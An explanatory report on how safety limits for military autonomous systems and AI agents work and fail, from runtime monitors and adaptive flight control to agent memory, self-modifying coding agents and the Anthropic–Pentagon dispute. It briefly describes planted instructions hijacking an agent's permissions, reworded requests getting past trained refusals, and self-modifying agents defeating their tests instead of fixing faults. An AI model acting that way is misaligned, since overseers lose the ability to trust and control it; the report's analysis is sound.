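- h(x) is the barrier function. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside.
- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, which gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state. The whole left side is therefore the rate at which h changes.
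- α is a function that the designer chooses. It is zero at zero and rises with h, and a simple choice is a constant times h.

The value of h is large far from the boundary, so the condition lets the vehicle approach quickly. At the boundary, the right side of the condition is zero, so the condition doesn't let h fall any further. At each instant, the software finds the command that meets the condition and is closest to the one the controller proposed.

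For the drone, let d be the distance to the fence in metres and v its speed towards the fence. If we ignore the delay, a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/8, which is the distance left over after full braking. With α(h) = 0.2h, the condition limits the drone's acceleration towards the fence. The limits at 20 m/s are as follows.

| Distance to fence | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
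| 250 m | 200 | 4 m/s², as much as the motors can give |
| 150 m | 100 | 0, so it may hold its speed |
| 100 m | 50 | −2 m/s², half braking |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 m/s², full braking |

In this form of the method, h has to include speed as well as distance, because a command to brake changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the method to constraints that a command affects only indirectly, such as a limit on distance alone. It also applies the method to robots that must step from one stone to the next without missing.

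*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that barrier-function filters, the smoother approach, can chatter (switch rapidly back and forth) and need computing time to find the closest safe command. It favours Simplex for vehicles with small computers and little time to react, which include most cheap drones.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

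The American F-16 fighter has carried a run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since late 2014. It has the parts of a Simplex controller, with the pilot as the complex controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last moment, though the pilot can override it.

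In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, watching from another jet, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third shout and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science describes two similar cases over Nevada, in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet and the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped.

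Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. That count is undated and may now be too low, since Air Force technicians were still maintaining the system in March 2026 (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026). Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

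Before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters. Even if every test was independent and realistic, that record would rule out only a failure rate above roughly one in 560 pull-ups. Much of the confidence in the system therefore has to come from the simplicity of its task. The ground stays where the map shows it, the aircraft's turning performance is well known, and a late pull-up rarely interferes with the mission because a pilot that close to a crash would almost always want to pull up anyway.

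### When the position is wrong

Auto GCAS and the drone's fence both depend on knowing where the aircraft is. Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, so a drone has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, whose error grows over time. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones.

Suppose the drone's position estimate is wrong by 100 m, so that the fence seems further away than it is. The monitor starts to brake when it calculates that 60 m remain, but the drone is already 40 m outside the fence and stops 100 m outside it. The monitor's arithmetic is correct, and its log will record a stop exactly at the boundary. The proof was about the estimated position, so it applies to the real position only while the two agree.

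Engineers can add the largest expected error to the margin, which here means braking 160 m inside the fence. The drone can then safely fly at full speed in any direction in only 46% of a square area one kilometre across, down from 77%. This works only if engineers know the largest error, and a spoofer can choose how large the error is. A better monitor would compare satellite navigation with the motion sensors and the camera, and turn the drone back when their readings conflict, although the drone would still need some idea of where home is.

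### Target lists, no-strike lists and confidence thresholds

Limits on what a weapon may attack are less reliable than limits on where it may fly. Software that enforces a list of permitted target classes checks only the perception model's label, so it will accept a timber lorry that the model mistakes for a launcher. Forces can exploit this weakness by using decoys or by painting or covering a vehicle to look like something else.

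A no-strike list contains the coordinates of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. The software can apply it without recognising anything, so it is a considerably firmer limit than a list of target classes. But it protects only places, not a family in a car, and only those that somebody has entered correctly and loaded. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the databases meant to catch such an error still showed the embassy at its old address. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without the list loaded.

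Confidence thresholds are an even weaker limit, because they help only when the model's wrong answers get low scores. Models can give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data. Whoever controls the settings can also lower the threshold when the software seems to be missing too much.

On paper, engineers can turn "do not hit civilians" into a barrier function, using the same mathematics as for the fence. The function, h, is the distance from the point of impact to the nearest civilian, minus the radius of the blast. To calculate h, the monitor needs the position of every civilian nearby, but its only source for that is usually the perception model whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. If the model misses a person, or labels a farmer with a long tool as a soldier with a launcher, the monitor leaves that person out of the calculation, finds that h is positive, and allows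 the strike.

A second perception model would help somewhat. If each model misses 10% of civilians and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. But smoke, darkness and odd viewing angles tend to confuse both models, particularly if developers trained them on similar pictures, so the true figure could be much closer to 10%. More fundamentally, a person's legal protection depends on what they are doing and not only on how they look, because under the law of armed conflict a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting.

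Engineers can enforce only substitutes for the original rule, such as staying 500 m from listed buildings, attacking only inside an area that civilians have left, or attacking only things that emit a military radar signal. Each substitute is useful if it fits the place, but none is the same as the rule. An approval that treats them as equivalent skips the difficult work of checking where they differ.

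### Abort commands and lost links

An operator sends an abort command to make a weapon break off an attack. The command depends on a radio link, a receiver that checks that the message is genuine, code that puts the abort ahead of everything else, and a person who notices the problem in time. It fails if the link is jammed or a hill blocks the signal between the operator and the drone.

Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what a drone does when the link fails. It can circle and wait, fly home, land, destroy itself or carry on. Flying home is usually the safest for people on the ground, but it lets anyone with a jammer turn back the whole attack. If the drone carries on, jamming won't turn it back, but its operators can no longer abort the attack. Designers accepted this trade-off in the drones in Ukraine that steer themselves through the last 500 metres. Operators have no way to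 abort an attack by Russia's V2U, at least in the versions without a modem.

One compromise lets the drone finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen but forbids it to choose another. Directive 3000.09 sets this limit for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact. Like limits on target classes, this limit works only if the drone can tell that the vehicle in view is still the one the person chose.

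### Tool permissions and trained refusals

An agent at a headquarters acts through software tools, so the sensible place to limit it is in ordinary code between the language model and those tools. An agent that plans fuel deliveries could have permission to read the stock database but no password for the system that sends orders. If the model then outputs a request to send an order, the code blocks it, regardless of any justification in the request.

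Limits on an agent's permissions fail when the permissions are poorly chosen. Developers often grant broad access because narrow access makes an agent fail halfway through a job. Permissions that look harmless individually may also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent may only be allowed to edit a list of suspected targets, but if another program sends drones to whatever is on the list, the agent can in effect start an attack. An enemy who plants instructions in a document that the agent reads can use every permission the agent has.

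A trained refusal is a different sort of limit because it is stored in the model's parameters. Developers train the model on examples until it tends to decline certain requests, but it may still comply if a user rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or trains the model further. The model can also refuse requests that nobody wanted it to refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

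The same order describes three kinds of limit that Anthropic places on Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways. Its commercial service also has safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the equivalent safeguard cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The third limit is a usage policy, which the court describes as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

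### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That unenforceable policy led to the largest dispute so far over who may limit military AI. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

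The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He also said the company had proposed that officials call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive systems, or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating it as essential. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

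The two laws led to two court cases with opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case covers sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". The judge found no evidence that Anthropic was one, and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The technical evidence in the record was one-sided in Anthropic's favor. It showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that a deployed model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

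On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in a case about a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counts as manipulation. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode, quotes the judges as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do.

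The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean, and the appeals judges said they did not disagree with the California court's conclusions. But the rulings conflict on whether the Pentagon retaliated. The California judge concluded that the Pentagon was punishing speech, while the appeals court saw only a contract dispute.

National Law Review notes that the appeals court's reading could cover any developer that can push a software update, or any online service that can cut off a customer who does not pay. The reading could also discourage safety training, since nearly every language model has refusals trained into it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Her worry is fair, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead.

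Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, it argued that the ruling exposes every government contractor to a law against hostile foreign actors. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude in the meantime.

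### Should a supplier have a veto?

The main argument for giving a supplier a veto over how customers use its model is that the company that trained the model has seen more of its failures than any customer has. Whether a use is lawful is a poor test of whether the software works, since a commander may lawfully use a model without knowing that it misidentifies one target in ten. Legislatures are also slow, so a supplier's terms may be the only outside limit on a new use for some years.

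One objection to giving the supplier a veto is that nobody elected it. Its views can change with its owners, and officers cannot rely on a tool that may refuse halfway through an operation. The veto also may not prevent much. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so if one company refuses, the work may move to another company's model, possibly a less reliable one. The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 already bars suppliers from disabling or modifying fielded systems without the government's approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

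A company that must approve operations by telephone, or that can switch off a model in use, would endanger the people who rely on it, and the ban on that kind of veto seems right. Declaring before the sale that a model is unfit for a certain use is quite different. Aircraft makers do this when they publish a maximum speed, and nobody regards that as taking command of military operations. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons was mostly of this second kind, since the company based it on how its models fail. The restriction on surveillance was more of a political judgement, and the argument from technical knowledge supports it less well.

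Someone must have the authority to hold the customer to a declared limit. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss who that should be. Nguyen's answer is Congress, which could write the limits into law. A statute would apply to every supplier's model, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing vendors.

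## In what ways can a system change its own programming?

A supplier's statement that its model is unfit for some use applies to the version it tested. Military software can change after that test in at least five ways, which differ in what changes, how fast it changes, and whether a person approves the result before the system acts on it.

| Kind of change | What changes | Who authorises it | How far it has got |
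|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control | Gains or weights in a flight controller | Engineers approve the rule and its limits in advance | In service |
| Retraining between missions | A model's parameters, and the code around it | A team releases each new version | In service |
| Online learning | A model's parameters, during a mission | Nobody, once someone has switched learning on | Military research since about 2010; combat use not established |
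| Agent memory | Stored notes and working priorities | Usually nobody | Common in commercial agents; armed forces are buying agents for headquarters |
| Self-written code | The system's own tools and program | Nobody approves the individual edits | Laboratory experiments |

Adaptive control also makes adjustments without a person approving each one. But engineers decide beforehand how the aircraft should respond and how far the controller may adjust itself, so its adjustments can only change how well it does a task that people have set. Only online learning, agent memory and self-written code can give a system a new tactic or priority without a person releasing the change.

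### Adaptive control on the X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air for control surfaces to push against. This made it hard to choose a gain, the number that determines how far a surface moves in response to an error, because a gain high enough to steady the aircraft in thin air would make it oscillate in thick air. Many aircraft take the gain from a stored table, and on two of the three X-15s the pilot selected it. The third, X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that found the gain by itself, without measuring airspeed.

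NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the method, which in simplified form has four steps:

1. The pilot moves the stick, and a simple electronic model calculates how fast an ideal aircraft would rotate in response.
2. The controller subtracts the aircraft's actual rate of rotation from the ideal one, multiplies the difference by the gain, and moves the surfaces by that amount.
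3. It keeps raising the gain until the surfaces begin a small, fast oscillation, which means that the control loop is on the verge of instability.
4. If the oscillation grows beyond a preset size, it lowers the gain again.

The controller therefore used the oscillation as its only measurement of the air outside, and anything that imitated or hid the oscillation led to a wrong gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and frequent control inputs from the pilot pushed the gain too low. Large commands could push it too high, because they saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation. The surfaces could move at only 26 degrees a second, and once an oscillation reached that limit it sustained itself. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a controller that was saturated in pitch could not also control roll. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable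 in roll.

NASA nevertheless judged the MH-96 superior to the fixed-gain systems for flights out of the atmosphere. The MH-96 also coped with changes to the aircraft, such as half an inch of experimental coating on one side of the tail.

### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence of events:

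- **10:30:07** The X-15 left the bomber at 45,000 feet with all systems working.
- **10:31:07** At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc. It disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.
- **10:31:40** Adams began rocking the wings for a planned test, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right.
- **10:32:28** Adams reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted rotation.
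- **10:33:05** Adams switched to a second stick that fired the small control rockets directly, but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96.
- **10:34:01** Adams radioed, "I'm in a spin."
- **10:34:30** After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and in a 45-degree dive.
- **10:34:37** The MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate.
- **10:34:54** The aircraft began to break up. Adams was killed.

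The adaptive controller was the last of several causes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Ground controllers told Adams that things looked "real good" while their data showed signs of trouble. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft could very likely have recovered if the ground controllers had aborted the mission.

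The two accounts differ slightly on the final seconds. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillating surfaces, while NASA's 1971 report emphasises that saturation left the aircraft without damping, so its violent motions continued until they exceeded its strength. In both accounts, the aircraft had already come out of the spin when the controller made it unflyable. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

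Work on adaptive controllers continued after the accident. The F-111, an American strike aircraft of the same period, entered service with a controller that adjusted its own gains. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the conditions of the crash in simulation and used what they learned to design a controller they describe as provably correct. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, Air Force test pilots have since validated a much more robust adaptive controller from the University of Illinois.

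### A neural network on the F-15

NASA later put a small neural network into the flight controls of the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The purpose was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and the network added corrections when the response differed too much from the intended one. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the rule by which the network learned in flight. In slightly simplified notation it is:

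dW/dt = −G(eB + L|e|W)

- W is the set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's corrections.
- e is the error signal, which grows as the aircraft's response departs from the intended one.
- B is the set of inputs to the network, such as the pitch command and the angle of attack.
- G sets how fast the weights change.
- L controls a pull back towards zero, which keeps the weights from growing without limit.

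If the nose keeps responding too weakly, e stays nonzero and the weights keep changing until the correction removes the error. The software repeated this calculation 80 times a second. Engineers also set upper and lower limits on the weights, and made the network ignore any error smaller than 120% of the error seen in ordinary simulated manoeuvres.

To test the network, NASA simulated a failure in the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wings. Normally the canards moved with the angle of attack according to a multiplier of 1.0, and making the multiplier negative made the aircraft less stable. Engineers measured the phase margin, the extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

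| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° |

The network restored almost all the lost margin, but when the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre without resetting it, its weights kept changing and one hit its limit. The aircraft followed the intended response more closely, but the loop's gain kept rising, which reduced the margin against fast oscillations. Bosworth explains that the learning rule did not measure stability margin, so it would respond to a shrinking margin only when oscillations began. The MH-96 had a related weakness, since it also raised its gain until oscillations began.

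The network ran on a single processor with no backup, so engineers had to assume that it might suddenly command a control surface to its full deflection. Their first monitor returned the aircraft to conventional control when it exceeded set limits. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that in a simulated failure this monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

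The engineers then added a limiter that monitored how quickly the network's commands changed. Commands could change quickly within a window, but the window itself moved slowly. If a command reached the edge of the window, the limiter held it there and signalled the network to stop learning. If this lasted more than a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over. With the limiter, the aircraft reached only about 2.3 g in the same simulated failure.

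The F-15's network learned online, in that its parameters changed during use. But it belongs with the MH-96 because people had decided in advance what response it should learn to produce, and the pilot chose when to engage it.

### Retraining between missions

Military models most often change when engineers retrain them on the ground and install the new version. The clearest public example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test AI pilots.

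In December 2022 AI programs flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, one group of programs fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range and another practised dogfights against software opponents. Engineers could switch between the two groups in minutes. They could also update a program with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours.

The trials then moved on to dogfights with a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 4,800 lines per flight. The number of lines is a poor guide to how much the behaviour changed, because a long rewrite may leave behaviour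 almost the same, while retraining can alter every parameter in a model without changing any code.

The Air Force could change flight-critical software this quickly because, as in the Simplex arrangement, flight safety did not depend on the AI pilot alone. Human pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI, though they never had to during the dogfights. An official on one of the programmes told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the aircraft's safety trip system was the key to flying updated programs so soon. An uncrewed combat aircraft would need the same protection without people on board.

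The work has since spread to other tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes an AI pilot that learned to evade missiles by flying billions of simulated missions in a matter of hours. Test pilots then flew it through more than 100 test points. When it behaved unexpectedly, engineers recreated the behaviour in simulation, corrected it and sent an update to the aircraft, also within hours. This is the company's own account, and it does not show how thoroughly anyone checked for new faults before each update.

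Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a live target using data from its own infrared sensor. The team also tested stricter safety rules to keep an AI pilot within limits its users had set. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. In all these trials, people decided which version would fly next.

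Updates in Ukraine follow the same pattern, but their pace depends largely on the enemy, because a new jamming method or type of camouflage can make last month's software much less useful. CSIS describes how Delta grew one application at a time as soldiers needed them. It also argues that Russia is learning from every engagement of its autonomous drones, though there too the developers do the learning rather than the drones.

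Attack drones are hard to learn from because they destroy themselves. Unless a drone transmits its video before impact, its developers lose the footage that would show why it missed. V2Us that fly without a modem probably transmit nothing.

### Learning during a mission

Online learning lets a system update itself during use, without waiting for engineers to do it. The system must survive long enough to use what it has learned, and it needs some signal that shows whether its last attempt worked. A one-way attack drone usually meets neither condition, because it is destroyed on impact and gets no feedback in flight on whether a vehicle it labelled a launcher was really a lorry.

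Electronic warfare suits online learning much better. A jammer transmits signals that stop an enemy radar from tracking an aircraft. Traditionally, it picks these signals from a library. When a radar sends an unfamiliar signal, specialists have to record it, study it in a laboratory and add a countermeasure to the library. A jammer that learns could try several techniques during the flight and monitor the radar's response. If the radar stops following the aircraft and returns to a wide search, the jamming has probably worked.

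A very simple version would keep a score Q for each technique and update it after every attempt:

new Q = old Q + 0.2 × (r − old Q)

Here r is 1 if the radar appears to lose the aircraft and 0 if it does not, and 0.2 sets how much each result counts. Suppose three techniques all start at 0.50. The first fails and falls to 0.40. The second works twice in a row and rises to 0.60, then 0.68. The jammer now ranks the second technique highest against this radar, and no engineer has chosen or even seen that ranking. The enemy can exploit this, for example by pretending to lose the aircraft so that the jammer learns to rely on a technique that does not work.

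Since about 2010, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded work on systems meant to detect a new signal, devise a countermeasure in the field and judge from the enemy's transmissions whether it worked. Its Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare programme targeted unfamiliar radio links, and its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme targeted unfamiliar radars.

Radars can adapt in a similar way, by changing their pulses when they meet interference, but many such changes don't involve learning. If a radar follows a fixed rule to pick the clearest of ten frequencies, it will respond to the same conditions in the same way next year. A radar learns only if its results change the rule it uses later.

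The DARPA programmes show that armed forces want jammers that learn in the field, but they don't show that any force has used one in combat. Electronic warfare software is so secret that a lack of public reports would prove little. The evidence is somewhat better for weapons that fire or explode. According to the available accounts, the V2U, the Zaporizhzhia drone and the X-62A were all trained on the ground.

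Once online learning is switched on, the system can update its parameters without a person approving each update. A commander can still authorise learning for one mission and have the crew restore the original parameters afterwards. That would stop changes from accumulating over several missions, but an error learned early in a flight could still affect the rest of it.

### Agents that keep a memory

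An agent can change its behaviour even if its model is frozen. Its output depends on three things, which we can write as

output = f(θ, request, memory)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Freezing the model fixes only θ, and in many designs the agent writes to its memory after every task.

Suppose an agent plans supply convoys for a brigade. On Monday an officer rejects a route along the coast because engineers are repairing a bridge, and the agent stores the note "avoid coastal road". The bridge reopens on Thursday. On Friday a different officer asks for the fastest route, and the agent leaves out the coastal road because of the note, which this officer has never seen. The agent's parameters and code are the same on Friday as they were on Monday.

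Priorities can shift in the same way. After two convoys come under attack, the agent may store a summary that describes enemy drones as the main danger. It may then rank every later plan by exposure to drones, even if the commander's order was to deliver fuel as quickly as possible. The order hasn't changed, but the summary now affects how the model interprets it.

Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent whose earlier options influence later ones, and which changes its priorities as the situation develops without waiting for explicit direction. They note that an agent with memory is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. An agent's set of tools can also grow after certification, as it gains access to new databases or sub-agents. These points seem right as a matter of design, but Richard and colleagues inferred the effects on testing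 from the properties of agents and did not measure them in a working headquarters, so the size of the shifts in practice remains unknown.

Commercial agents already keep memories between sessions. An administrator may decide whether an agent has a memory, but individual notes usually need no approval. A headquarters could restore a release step by clearing the memory after each shift, or by having an officer approve every note that is kept. Clearing the memory would discard context meant for the next shift. Approving every note would take time, and the officer would probably still approve a harmless-looking note about a bridge.

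### Programs that rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit files can also edit the program that runs it. The idea is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for most practical software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues used testing instead of proof. Their coding agents try out changes to their own code and keep the useful ones.

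The loop starts with one agent, built on a frozen language model, and repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores, and those with few offspring so far.
2. The model examines records of tasks on which the parent failed and proposes an improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
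4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and receives a score.
5. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that lowers the score now may make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generated several solutions and picked the best. The language model's parameters stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around it. Newer models score higher without any such loop. The researchers also found that an agent could raise its score by defeating the check instead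 of fixing the fault.

In this experiment, people still chose the tasks, wrote the procedure that selected parents, and ran everything in an isolated environment, but they did not approve each edit before the new agent ran. *Hyperagents* (2026), by some of the same researchers, also lets the agent edit the procedure that generates its improvements. People authorise the experiment as a whole, and the software can then change both how it works and how it looks for changes.

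Both are laboratory systems built for programming and similar tasks, not for weapons. The Pentagon's rules on AI-written code, which require a person to approve any change to a safety-critical function, would rule out this kind of loop in a flight controller. A milder form could appear in a headquarters much sooner. An agent with permission to write and run scripts might write one that sorts possible targets by distance from the front, save it as a tool and use it again the next day. The agent would have added to its own program, and an officer who saw only the sorted list would have no reason to ask where the script came from.

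## Why is a system that changes itself hard to predict?

To predict how a system will behave after it changes itself, engineers need to know what the change will be and what else it will affect. They usually know neither, because the change depends on data the system has not yet received, and because the same parameters in a trained model help produce thousands of different outputs. A correction for one kind of picture can therefore worsen the model's response to another.

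### Forgetting after an update

The usual reason for an update is distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a model and the data it meets in use. Snow falls, or the enemy starts to cover its lorries with netting. The obvious fix is to train the model further on new pictures. Each step of that training changes the parameters by a simple rule:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

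Here θ stands for the parameters, L is the model's error on the new pictures, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The formula does not include the old pictures, so it does not account for the harm if a step that helps with netting also ruins the recognition of bare lorries. This can lead to an abrupt loss of old skills, known as catastrophic forgetting.

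Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured this forgetting in a detector that finds drones in thermal images. They trained the detector on three public datasets in turn. The first contains mostly medium-sized drones, and the third almost only small and tiny ones. After each round, they tested the detector on the first dataset again and scored it from 0 to 1, where a higher score means finding more drones with fewer false alarms.

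| Drones in the first dataset | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.060 |
| Medium | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.079 |
| Large | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.000 |
| All sizes | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.068 |

In the third round of training, the detector forgot nearly everything it had learned earlier and gained little in return, scoring at best 0.083 on the new dataset. The size of the change to its trained parameters didn't predict this loss. By the researchers' measure, those parameters moved less in the third round than in the second, when the detector forgot hardly anything.

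In the second round the researchers used distillation, which penalises a model for departing from the outputs of a frozen copy of the earlier version. They did not repeat that round without distillation, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the result. When they repeated the third round with 300 old pictures mixed in, balanced across the sizes of drone, the score on the first dataset ended at about 0.36 or 0.45, depending on how they picked the pictures. Each figure comes from a single run. So careful updating helps, but it requires old pictures and some idea of which old skills matter. The experiments took around a hundred hours on a supercomputer, and Nguyen and colleagues did not investigate whether a small onboard computer could carry out the same updates.

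Forgetting is often milder than this. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 30 combinations of language model and further training, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models. It compared answers question by question, because an average can hide losses. A model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right both before and after an update may now get ten of the original 80 wrong and ten others right. Similarly, a target detector's average accuracy could stay level while it stops recognising one type of ambulance.

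### Learning from data the system selects

A system that learns during use affects the data it learns from. The learning jammer described earlier had scores of 0.40, 0.68 and 0.50 for its three techniques after three attempts. If it always uses the technique with the highest score, it won't try the third until the second begins to fail, even if the third is much better. Engineers can make it try the others at random now and then, but each trial may fail against a real radar.

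The clearest analysis of this problem comes from policing. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and the police send patrols there. The crimes that those patrols find then go back into the software as data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest version there are two districts, A and B, and one patrol. The urn starts with *a* balls for district A and *b* balls for district B. Each day goes as follows:

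1. Somebody draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to that district and puts the ball back.
2. The patrol finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's crime rate, which is *p* in A and *q* in B.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, somebody adds another ball for that district.

The share of A's balls in the urn is therefore both the software's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. On a given day, the chance of adding a ball for A is a/(a+b) × p, and the chance of adding one for B is b/(a+b) × q. It follows that when a ball does go in, the probability that it is for A is

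ap/(ap + bq)

If the two crime rates are equal, p and q cancel, which leaves a/(a+b), the share of the balls that A already has. If A holds 70% of the balls, then on average 70% of the new balls will be for A, so the split has no tendency to return to half. It eventually settles at a random value that depends on the early draws and the starting balls. With one ball each at the start, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one of two identical districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

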